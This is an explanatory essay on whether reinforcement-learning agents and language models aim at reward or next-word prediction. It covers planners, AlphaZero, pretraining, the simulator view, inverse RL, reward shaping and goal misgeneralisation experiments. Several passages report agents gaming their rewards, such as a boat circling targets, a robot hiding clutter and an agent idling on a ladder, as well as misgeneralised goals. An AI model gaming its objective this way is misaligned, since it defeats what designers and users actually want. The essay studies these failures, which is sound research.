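Since 2023, Turner's essay has carried a note limiting it to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the environment. Some other systems use a prediction of reward to choose their outputs. In a very simple one, a language model writes sixteen answers, a reward model (a network trained to predict people's ratings) scores each, and the system shows the user the highest-scoring one. The system as a whole selects for the score every time it runs, even if nobody trained the language model on that score.

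A planner does something similar with actions. It uses a model to predict where each sequence of actions would lead and a reward predictor to score the results, then searches for the sequence with the highest total. The planner clearly aims at *predicted* reward, because editing the reward predictor changes its behaviour straight away, without further training.

Predicted reward can differ from actual reward. If the planner's reward predictor learned in the original corridor, it could have learned to predict a reward of 1 for touching the lamp, reaching the right-hand end or moving the counter. Only the last of these would lead the planner to the plate. The uncertainty about the corridor agent's goal is therefore now uncertainty about what its predictor has learned.

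Learned value functions are a less clear exception. A Q-learning agent such as DQN picks the action with the highest estimate of future reward, so reward seems to be its target. But once training stops, those estimates may amount to a fixed list of numbers for each cell, in which case the agent will ignore a moved lamp, as the table agent does. Many policy-gradient methods also learn a value function but use it only to supply the baseline, so developers can discard it after training without changing how the policy behaves.

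Designers usually give an agent its reward function, but people often make up their own goals. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes an agent that chooses goals by how much better than expected it could do at them. If it could get a reward of 0.73 from a goal but expects only 0.40, that goal scores 0.33. Once the agent has learned to expect 0.73, the score falls to 0 and it looks for another goal. Errors in predicting reward normally only train an agent, but here they also determine which goals it pursues.

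### AlphaZero and Gwern's objection

The argument over exceptions has centred on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. Given a position, its network estimates which moves are promising and who will win. A tree search uses those estimates to decide which lines of play to explore further, and AlphaZero plays the move the search selects. The network trains on games AlphaZero plays against itself, learning to predict the search's choices and the final results.

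Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected that Turner's claim fails for systems that plan, such as AlphaZero. Turner answered that training a network to evaluate positions and then searching with its evaluations does not make the whole system aim at reward. The system could be aiming at something that correlated with reward in training, such as capturing pieces. Turner would accept Gwern's description if the system relied mainly on searching on the reward itself, but denies that AlphaZero works this way.

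Gwern replied that, given enough time, the search would follow every line to the end of the game and score it by the actual result, so errors in the network's estimates would no longer matter. On this view, the network saves time by storing earlier search results, and it would be odd to say that adding it changes what the system is aiming at. Gwern also pointed out that when programs of this kind are ahead, they give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, because the reward counts only winning and not the margin.

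Suppose AlphaZero's network rates a capture at 0.9 and a quiet move at 0.6, but the capture loses by force four moves later. If the search reaches the loss, AlphaZero plays the quiet move, as Gwern would expect. If it runs out of time before reaching the loss, it may take the piece out of a habit its network learned in training. More search time brings its play closer to what the true result requires, so Gwern's description fits better the longer AlphaZero searches and the nearer the game is to its end.

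AlphaZero's search tree contains only legal moves, so even a perfect search would look for ways to win under the rules and could never find a plan to change the number in a training log. AlphaZero therefore largely pursues reward if "reward" means the result of the game, but not if it means the logged number.

Another of Gwern's objections applies even to plain policy-gradient training, and so to the cases Turner meant to cover. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a network with no memory learns to pull the left lever. If someone then freezes its weights and moves the reward to the right lever, the network will keep pulling the left one forever. Turner had this kind of policy in mind.

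Suppose another network has a memory and receives a record of its recent rewards, and the lever that gives reward keeps changing during training. The update formula is the same as before, but a policy that adapts to the changes gets more reward, so training favours it. The finished network has learned a way to find reward that no longer needs the training procedure. After a switch, it might pull the wrong lever five times, get nothing, and change to the other one while its weights stay frozen.

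So a training method with no search and no model of the environment can still produce a policy that tracks reward, if the policy receives its rewards as input and must respond to them to do well. Turner's point about definitions still holds, since the memoryless network learned from the same kind of reward and doesn't track it. The prediction is less secure for any system that receives its scores as input and trains on tasks where the scores are useful. It is also unclear whether the network with a memory pursues the reward itself. If someone fed it false reports that the left lever was giving rewards, it would pull the left lever, because its weights are frozen and those reports are its only information about which lever to pull.

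## Whether language models aim to predict the next word

Language models begin with supervised learning on existing text, a stage called pretraining. At each position in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every token) in its vocabulary. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which compares these probabilities with targets of 1 for the word that came next and 0 for all the others. Teaching slides from Vassar College (2025) show that the zeros remove every term but one, leaving the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct word, the same loss as in the corridor example. A probability of 0.9 for the correct word again gives a loss of about 0.11 nats, while 0.05 gives about 3.0.

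Suppose a passage begins "I wrote a" and continues with "book", and the vocabulary has only three words. The update raises the logit of the word that came next in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that word's own probability. With a step size of 0.5, the result is:

| Word | Probability before | Direction and size of push | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
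| letter | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.39 |
| book | 0.30 | +0.7 | 0.43 |
| waffle | 0.20 | −0.2 | 0.18 |

The loss on this word falls from 1.20 to 0.85. A policy-gradient update would change the network in exactly the same way if the network had sampled "book" with an advantage of 1, but here the passage's writer chose the word.

Over many passages, the average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each word comes next. If "letter" follows "I wrote a" 60% of the time and "book" 40%, a network that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67, the lowest possible. A network that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98.

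### Predicting a fixed text and writing a new one

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, say that people often confuse training a network to predict the next word with generating text. During training, the network predicts each word from the real words before it, even where it would have written something else. To generate text, it samples a word from its own probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts the next word from the result.

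As Butlin pointed out, when a network is trained to predict the next word of existing text, its predictions never affect its next input. So no update rewards it for steering the text towards something easier to predict. For example, the word after "Once upon a" is almost certainly "time", so a network might give "Once" a high probability at the start of every sentence to make later words easier to predict. But the passage would continue as its author wrote it, so the network would be penalised for a bad prediction and gain nothing later.

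Training incentives don't determine what a network does in new situations, so a trained network could still steer text when it writes. Some language models get stuck repeating a phrase, which looks like steering, but a simpler explanation is that a phrase that has just appeared three times in a row often appears again in real text, and the network never learns from the results of its own words during pretraining.

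Critics of next-word prediction often point out that small errors add up during generation. With a 1% chance of error at each word, the chance of at least one error in 200 words is over 86%. Bachmann and Nagarajan think training can have a worse problem. Suppose several corridors lead out of a room, only one contains a lamp, and a network must write out the route to the lamp cell by cell. During training, the network is given the correct first cell before it predicts the second, so it can get every later cell right by following the corridor. Only the first cell requires working out where the lamp is, and the rest of the answer no longer helps the network learn how to do that.

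Bachmann and Nagarajan found that two different network architectures failed on a path-finding task, even when the new problems were of the same type as the training problems. Training the networks to predict several future words at once fixed the failure in some settings. So training a network to predict the next word may not make it good at doing so, or make it aim to do so.

### Preparing for later words

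A language model can learn to think ahead, even though the loss at each position measures only the prediction of the next word. When the network processes a word, it stores intermediate results that it can use at later positions. If a stored result helps it predict a word twenty positions later, the loss on that later word sends a gradient back to the earlier computation. Training can therefore change what the network stores about the text to improve later predictions, though the text itself stays fixed.

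Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways a network could compute information that helps it predict later words. In pre-caching, the network computes something useless for the current word because it will help later. With breadcrumbs, the computation most useful for the current word is also useful later. To tell the two apart, they trained networks "myopically", blocking the gradients that run from later losses to earlier positions.

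The first experiment used a task with numbers, in which some answers required adding up the sines of ten earlier inputs. Ordinary networks learned to compute each sine in advance, which is called pre-caching, though it didn't help with the prediction at that position. Their loss was below 0.1. Myopic networks, which weren't trained to make earlier computations useful for later predictions, had a loss of about 1 or higher, and a network that always answered 0 would have scored 1.26. In real language, myopic training did much less harm to small models such as GPT-2, which suggests that what they computed to predict the next word was mostly also what helped them predict later words. Pre-caching became more important in larger models.

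Hanna and Ameisen later looked for plans inside the open Qwen-3 models (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). They gave the models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. In the model with 14 billion parameters, they found internal features that represented "accountant" and made "an" more likely. Turning such features off made the model worse at producing "an", and strengthening them helped smaller models that had been getting it wrong.

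Longer plans are less common. Before Hanna and Ameisen's study, other researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model represented "rabbit" before starting the second line, and changing that representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen-3 models often picked a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to fit it. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters.

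None of this requires a network to try to make its text predictable. People often write "an" because they are about to write a noun such as "accountant", so a network that anticipates the noun predicts the article better.

### Alexander on jobs and species

If next-word prediction can produce plans, calling a language model "just" a next-word predictor seems misleading. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the phrase confuses what shaped a model with what its thinking consists of.

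Alexander compares people and AI systems at several levels. Evolution built human brains, and companies build AI systems. Neither could specify everything in advance, so both relied on learning. According to a theory called predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input, much as language models learn by predicting words. In doing so, they learn a model of the world. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Years later, an adult carrying the one is doing arithmetic, and isn't thinking about the teacher's next word or about having children, which evolution selected for.

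Alexander cites research into how a model predicts line breaks, which are tokens like any other. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where a line will end in text of fixed width. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens so far and represents the running count as a position on a curve in a space with several dimensions. It then predicts the break by transforming these curves, rather than by looking up how often a line break follows a particular word.

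The example supports Alexander's claim about mechanisms. It's weaker evidence about goals, because the geometry still serves to predict a token. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because a language model outputs a probability for every possible next word, while a person doing sums doesn't output a number of descendants. "Next-word predictor" therefore describes part of what the model does now, as well as how it was trained.

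We can learn little about how a language model chooses its words from the fact that it produces them one at a time. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that a good enough next-word predictor could therefore reproduce any distribution over texts, including the distribution of texts written by a careful planner.

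### Embers of autoregression

Even if we can't infer how a model thinks from its training problem, we may still be able to predict where it will go wrong. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, call this the teleological approach, after *telos*, the Greek word for a goal. (Autoregression means predicting each word from the ones before.) They start from a model's training task, training text and architecture, then ask what habits these would produce. They draw a comparison with back pain, which people suffer because they walk on two legs with a mammalian body that evolved for walking on four.

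Their main prediction was that models would do better when the right answer was a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. One such task is decoding a shift cipher. In rot-13, the writer moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and the reader moves it back, so only one answer is right.

Bayes' rule shows why probability might matter anyway. The probability of an answer given a coded message is proportional to

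P(message | answer) × P(answer).

A perfect decoder gives the first factor a value of 0 for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. An imperfect decoder gives some wrong answers a value above 0, so the second factor can change the result. Suppose the letters fit the correct, rare word 10 times as well as a wrong, common one, but the common word is 50 times as frequent. The wrong word is then 5 times as probable. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models carry out this calculation, only that their behaviour should look as if they did.

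GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, and 13% when it was an improbable one. Its mistakes often replaced strange text with something more ordinary, as when it changed the invented name "Annathon" to "Annabeth". How common the task was also affected its accuracy. Rot-13, which shifts each letter by 13 places, is popular on internet forums for hiding spoilers, and GPT-4 correctly decoded a rot-13 message that said "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer online, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

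The version published the following year, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found the same kinds of sensitivity to probability. McCoy and colleagues claimed that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do the harder ones.

These results are now out of date. Already in 2024, reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, did much better. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. But its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable,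 and it tended to write more reasoning when the answer was improbable. When they made the sorting task harder, o1 did better at alphabetical order than at the rarer reverse order.

More recent studies use the cipher mainly as a tool. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that automatically generated instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, perhaps because they explained how to wrap around the end of the alphabet. This fits McCoy and colleagues' view that such tasks are harder but not impossible. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes asking models which shift produced a string of random letters. No shift is more plausible than another, so any consistent preference must come from the model. The old scores do not establish a limit on what models can do. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that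 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026.

GPT-4's decoding mistakes were also failures to predict text. If a coded message and its correct solution appeared in the training text, the best next-word prediction would be the correct solution, so GPT-4's "apocalypse" would have had a very high loss. Where GPT-4 hadn't learned enough to decode the message, it produced common text instead. These mistakes are evidence of what shaped the model, as back pain is evidence that humans had four-legged ancestors, but they don't show that the model now aims to predict text more than to decode it.

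### The simulator view

Text on the internet comes from people who want incompatible things. A network that predicts this text well has to be able to continue both a prosecutor's speech and the defence's reply, or both a villain's plan and the hero's attempt to stop it. On the simulator view, the goals in such texts belong to the characters and not to the network that produces the text.

Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* describes three kinds of advanced AI that early writers on AI safety imagined. An agent would pursue a built-in goal, a genie would carry out orders, and an oracle would answer questions. The pseudonymous writer Janus argued that models like GPT were none of these. They could play an agent, an oracle, or an opponent of either, depending on the text.

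*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes giving the start of a story to the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a version that had been through only pretraining. In the story, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model continued with David writing a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needed some representation of what David wanted, but it did not need to want the job itself.

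The view also explains why prediction is an odd goal to attribute to the network. An agent that wanted its predictions to be accurate would have reason to produce easily predicted text, to get better at prediction and to stop anyone from switching it off. Pretraining doesn't reward any of these behaviors, so anyone who expects them from a base model needs a further argument.

After pretraining, developers train the model to answer as a helpful assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly refines the Assistant, one of many characters the network can already produce. They are unsure how complete this account is. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system running the Assistant, with no goals of its own. At the other, the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In between, the network might have a simple mechanism that chooses which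 character to play, and that choice could serve a goal that no character has.

Some evidence favours the operating system view. Given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated them as part of a programming notebook and produced the technical data that would normally come next, instead of a poem.

A coin-flip test is harder to explain this way. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a dice problem, the kind of task it prefers, if a coin landed heads, and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, some with the preferred task on tails, it gave a much higher probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task. The base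 model usually stayed near 50%.

A good predictor of coin flips should have stayed near 50% too. The words were also the user's, so the model was not simply speaking as the Assistant. Perhaps later training gave the network some preference about how the conversation should go, or the Assistant's preferences influenced the network's predictions of other people's words. Marks and colleagues don't think their evidence is enough to decide between these explanations.

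### Where the claims conflict

Alexander is writing about what happens inside a model, and McCoy and colleagues about which mistakes to expect from it, so both can be right. They differ on arithmetic, though. *Embers of Autoregression* recommends viewing a model that does mathematics as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems", while Alexander compares its work to ordinary human calculation.

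GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When McCoy and colleagues changed the numbers to 7/5 and 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. A general method for arithmetic would have worked equally well on both, so their description fit that model better. But people also make more mistakes with unfamiliar sums, so the model's uneven performance doesn't mean that it wasn't doing arithmetic.

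The simulator view is compatible with a network using intricate geometry to produce a character, and with it producing that character less well when the words are rare. It conflicts with the claim that the network itself wants accurate predictions, because on the simulator view the network has no wants. If a base model writing its own text chose less plausible wording to make later words easier to predict, that would be evidence for the claim and against the simulator view.

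Without evidence of that kind, there is little reason to call prediction a goal of a base model, though it fairly describes what the model was trained to do and what it outputs. The weights may still have the function of reducing the loss, as Goldstein and Levinstein hold, since a function doesn't require a goal. If the model has also been through reinforcement learning, prediction is doubtful even as a description, because the model's score in that training depends on text it wrote itself.

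## Why behaviour in training leaves the goal open

A system's behaviour, even when observed throughout training, rarely reveals its goal. Inverse reinforcement learning studies this problem by trying to infer the reward an agent is maximising from its policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that many rewards can fit the same policy, even if the agent behaves perfectly and the observer knows what it would do in every situation.

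The simplest reward that fits is 0 for everything. Every policy then has a return of 0, so every policy is optimal, including walking to the lamp and bumping into a wall forever. Any other constant works too, as long as the agent can't affect how long a run lasts. (In the corridor it can, which is why an extra 1 at every step would train the agent to avoid the lamp.)

It is implausible that an agent which reliably reaches a lamp is maximising a constant reward, so researchers add assumptions to rule such answers out. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes several. Early methods chose the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That excludes constant rewards, but it may not pick the goal people have in mind. If the corridor agent gets 1 for reaching the lamp, a step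 right from cell 4 beats a step left by 0.19. If it instead gets 1 for each step right and −1 for each step left, the margin is 0.29, and the gap between the two margins is larger in the other cells. The rule would therefore choose the reward for going right over the reward for reaching the lamp.

Another common assumption is that agents make mistakes at random, but make serious ones less often. The pattern of mistakes then shows how much each outcome matters to the agent. Observers can also watch the agent in more environments. If it acts optimally in all of them, a wide enough range will distinguish rewards that lead to the same behaviour in only some environments, as moving the lamp did.

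### Rational, perverse or indifferent

All these methods assume something about how well the agent pursues its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens without that assumption. They divided an agent into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. An agent that always steps right fits at least these three descriptions:

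| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for each step right, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for each step right, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | Steps right whatever the reward is |

An agent trained to behave a certain way could be rationally pursuing a goal, pursuing the opposite of what it wants, or acting without any preferences. More observations won't show which, because all three descriptions predict the same action in every possible situation.

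We might hope to choose the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and found that this doesn't help either. Any full description must contain enough information to generate the policy, and each of these three adds very little to that minimum. A realistic description of a person is longer, because it has to include their biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few more lines of code, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who gets what they want from someone who perversely gets what they hate. (These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any description short.)

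Assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational help to infer a goal from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Observation alone can't supply them. People must share some of them, since they often agree about when someone has made a mistake.

This result is more troubling for an AI assistant trying to learn what a person wants than for an engineer trying to predict a network. The assistant needs to know whether the person likes what they keep choosing, whereas the engineer can use any of the three descriptions because they make the same predictions. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the complete policy, which nobody does for a large network. The engineer has seen the network act in only some situations and has to guess how it will act in others, so it still matters whether the agent's goal is the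 lamp or the right-hand side.

### Paying for progress

An agent that gets a reward only at the lamp may wander for a long time before it learns anything. To speed up learning, designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions leave the best policy unchanged.

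Suppose the designer adds the change in cell number to each step's reward, so a step right adds 1 and a step left subtracts 1. Doubling back gains nothing, because the agent loses as much going left as it earns going right again. The best policy is still to walk straight to the lamp.

The general rule takes the discount into account. The designer gives each situation a number, called its potential, and adds this to the reward for each step:

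γ × (potential of the new situation) − (potential of the old situation)

In the corridor, let the potential be minus the number of cells left to the lamp, with γ = 0.9. A step from cell 1 to cell 2 then earns an extra 0.9 × (−3) + 4, or 1.3, and a step back subtracts 0.6. After discounting, the extra rewards for a run that starts in cell 1 add up to 4, whether the agent walks straight to the lamp, doubles back or never arrives. Since every policy gains the same amount, their ranking stays the same.

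If the designer gives a reward of 1 for each step right but forgets to penalize steps left, walking straight to the lamp yields a return of 4.17, including the reward for the lamp. Walking to cell 4 and then pacing between cells 3 and 4 forever yields 6.16, so the best policy never touches the lamp.

Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based rewards are the only additions safe in every environment. They traced some well-known shaping failures to other kinds of reward. In one early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got rewards for moving closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles.

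Safe shaping makes it even harder to infer a reward from behaviour. An agent rewarded only for the lamp and one that also received these progress rewards have the same best policy wherever the lamp is, so an observer can't tell which reward each one had by watching them act optimally.

### Rewards that mix means with ends

Shaping rewards are deliberate, but a reward can also include steps towards a goal by accident. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies rewards that mix instrumental goals with terminal goals, which people want for their own sake.

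Their formal example has three states, and these numbers show how it works:

1. In the common state the agent gets 0. Each attempt to leave has a 1 in 100 chance of success and takes it to the instrumental goal.
2. At the instrumental goal the agent gets −1 per step. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
3. At the terminal goal it gets 100, then returns to the common state.

An agent that always moves on completes a circuit in 102 steps on average and earns a reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal gets −1 per step forever, the worst possible result.

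The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, where value includes the rewards that come later. Its value is about 97 relative to the common state, because it is one step away from the reward of 100. If the designers train the agent on a mixture of 95% reward and 5% value, the instrumental goal gives about 3.9 per step, while completing circuits gives only about 1.02. The best policy for the mixture is therefore to stop at the instrumental goal. In this example, any mixture with more than about 2% value has this effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed amount of mixing, however small, has the same effect if the final reward is large enough and the wait in the common state is long enough.

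A reward learned from people's choices can easily include value. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it and choose them for her health. Developers often train reward models by asking people to compare short clips of behaviour, and people tend to prefer a clip that ends close to success. A common method assumes that their choices reflect only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose by value, and each comparison is between two single steps, then with enough data the method learns value instead of reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

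Researchers trained an agent on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a reward function learned from people. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function rewarded it for being at the top of the ladder, where it could stay with no time limit, while completing the level would end the game and any further reward. The agent therefore stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

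The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely be exact mixtures of this kind. But the ladder agent had the same two options as the agent in that example: an end it could reach only once and a means it could keep getting reward from forever. If the value of being on the ladder had been added to the reward as a potential, the agent would have gained nothing by staying there.

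### CoinRun

The ladder agent did what its faulty reward encouraged. The CoinRun agents had a correct reward, but they still generally ran past the coin when it wasn't in its usual place at the right-hand end of the level. These experiments, by Langosco and colleagues, were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation. The agents got a reward of 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else, and they trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The levels varied enough that the agents had to learn to deal with enemies and obstacles instead of memorising a sequence of moves, and they kept this skill when the coin moved.

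Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so more often reduced it further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level went on to find coins anywhere.

A little variety in the training data isn't always enough to make a system learn the intended goal. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agents relied less on the corner as the region grew, but they didn't stop until it was quite large. Even when the region was small, the rewards distinguished the cheese from the corner, so the ambiguity of the training data explains only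 part of the failure.

In another maze, an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The experimenters then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, so it had learned more about the colour than the shape, although nothing in its training made either choice correct.

In a third game, the agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It seemed to treat collecting keys as an end in itself, even though its reward, unlike the ladder agent's, was only for the end, opening chests, and not for the means.

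### Wrong goals and wrong objectives

Goal misgeneralisation and a badly written objective can look alike, since in both cases a capable system does something its designers didn't want. Langosco and colleagues distinguish them by how well the system scores on the reward it was trained on. A system with a badly written objective still scores well when it behaves badly, while a system whose goal has misgeneralised scores poorly.

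The designers of a boat-racing game wanted an agent to complete laps quickly, and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished a lap. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, so it hides things under the furniture. The boat and the robot both score well, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets no reward.

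The same behaviour can be a case of goal misgeneralisation or of a misspecified reward, depending on which reward the designers wrote. Suppose they want an agent to reach the lamp, and it walks to cell 5 when the lamp is in cell 1. If they rewarded it for reaching the lamp, its goal has misgeneralised, but if they rewarded it for reaching cell 5, the reward was misspecified and the agent is doing exactly what they rewarded.

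The two failures need different remedies. The boat's designers could stop rewarding it for hitting the same targets repeatedly. The CoinRun reward already specified the coin, so rewriting it would not have helped, and the experimenters had to change the levels instead. A system can also have both a flawed objective and a learned goal that differs from it.

### What survives a second round of training

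Because developers train language models in stages, we also need to know whether a later stage replaces the goals from an earlier one. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that had to reach a coloured shape in a small maze. The agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the shape and −0.1 for every other step.

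The 12 goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object, then trained a separate copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

They tested the agents in mazes with two objects, and recorded which one each agent reached first or whether it ran out of time. There were 276 pairs of objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been a goal, and each agent had 100 tries at each pair.

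Training had never taught the agents to choose between two possible goals, so they might have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young used three quarters of each agent's results to give every object a score, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. Leaving out near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

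These scores showed what each agent had come to favour:

- **Some features mattered more.** Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent that learned to reach a red cross preferred crosses to other red things.
- **Old preferences survived.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds.
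- **Shared features crowded out new ones.** If both goals were red, the second stage strengthened the preference for red and taught the agent much less about the new shape.
- **Order could matter.** If the goals shared a feature, swapping the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. If they had nothing in common, order made little difference.

Brown and Young explain most of this with a simple model. It gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's score is the sum of the two. Training raises the values of the current goal's colour and shape until its score is high enough, then stops. Suppose all values start at 0, every feature learns equally fast, and training stops at a score of 1. The model then gives these values:

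| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the values of blue and diamond persist because the second stage contains no blue diamonds, so liking them never reduces the agent's reward. In the third row, a red cross already scores 0.5 when the second stage begins, because it is red. The score needs to rise by only another 0.5, which red and cross share equally. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

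The full model also lets some features learn faster than others, and lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. Its 57 adjustable numbers were the same for all 298 agents in the larger dataset, which included agents that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The table shows how far each model's predictions were from the agents' actual choices, measured by KL divergence, where lower is better:

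| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 |

An agent's earlier training helped predict its behaviour, but knowing the order of the stages added very little on average. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the behaviour of agents trained in two fairly well, with an error of 0.185.

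The study used one kind of network and one training algorithm, only in mazes and with at most two stages. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, though the many similar combinations of goals partly make up for that. The preference for shape over colour is a known tendency of image-processing networks of this kind, so other systems may favour different features. The study gives a reason to check whether earlier goals survive in language models, but it doesn't show how often they do.

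### Wrong goal or shallow habit?

A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agents learned no goal at all, only a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. The sceptic could be right by the standard of Hubinger and colleagues, which requires an inner search with its own objective. Langosco and colleagues don't claim that their agents contain such a search.

The agents' own value estimates support the sceptic. During training, a part of the network called the critic estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest near the end of a level, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. But in the test with the permeable wall, the agents went straight past the wall, where the critic's estimates were highest. The agents' goal was the wall if we judge by the critic's estimates, but moving right if we judge by their behaviour. This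 mismatch is easier to understand if the movement was a habit.

It is also unclear whether the coin influenced the agents at all. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it somewhat less often, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level. But a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), suggests that a similarly small 3.63% advantage may have come from avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck rather than from looking for the coin.

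The maze experiment is harder to explain as a habit. Each maze was new, and the generation method left only one route between any two places. To reach the top right corner, an agent often has to move away from it first, so always moving up and right would leave it stuck in a dead end. The agents still reached the corner, so they must have learned something that connects a maze's layout to a destination, whether or not they search for a route as a person would.

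Brown and Young's results fit both interpretations. We'd expect an agent with goals to have consistent preferences, but their model explains these preferences with only a fixed amount of attraction to each colour and shape. An agent could have such preferences without representing any outcome it wants to bring about.

The keys and chests agent shows how hard this distinction can be to draw. Collecting keys it doesn't need looks like pursuing a goal, since it has to find each one in an unfamiliar maze. But the game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of a run trying to reach them, as if it were drawn to anything that looked like a key.

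## Which motives training favours

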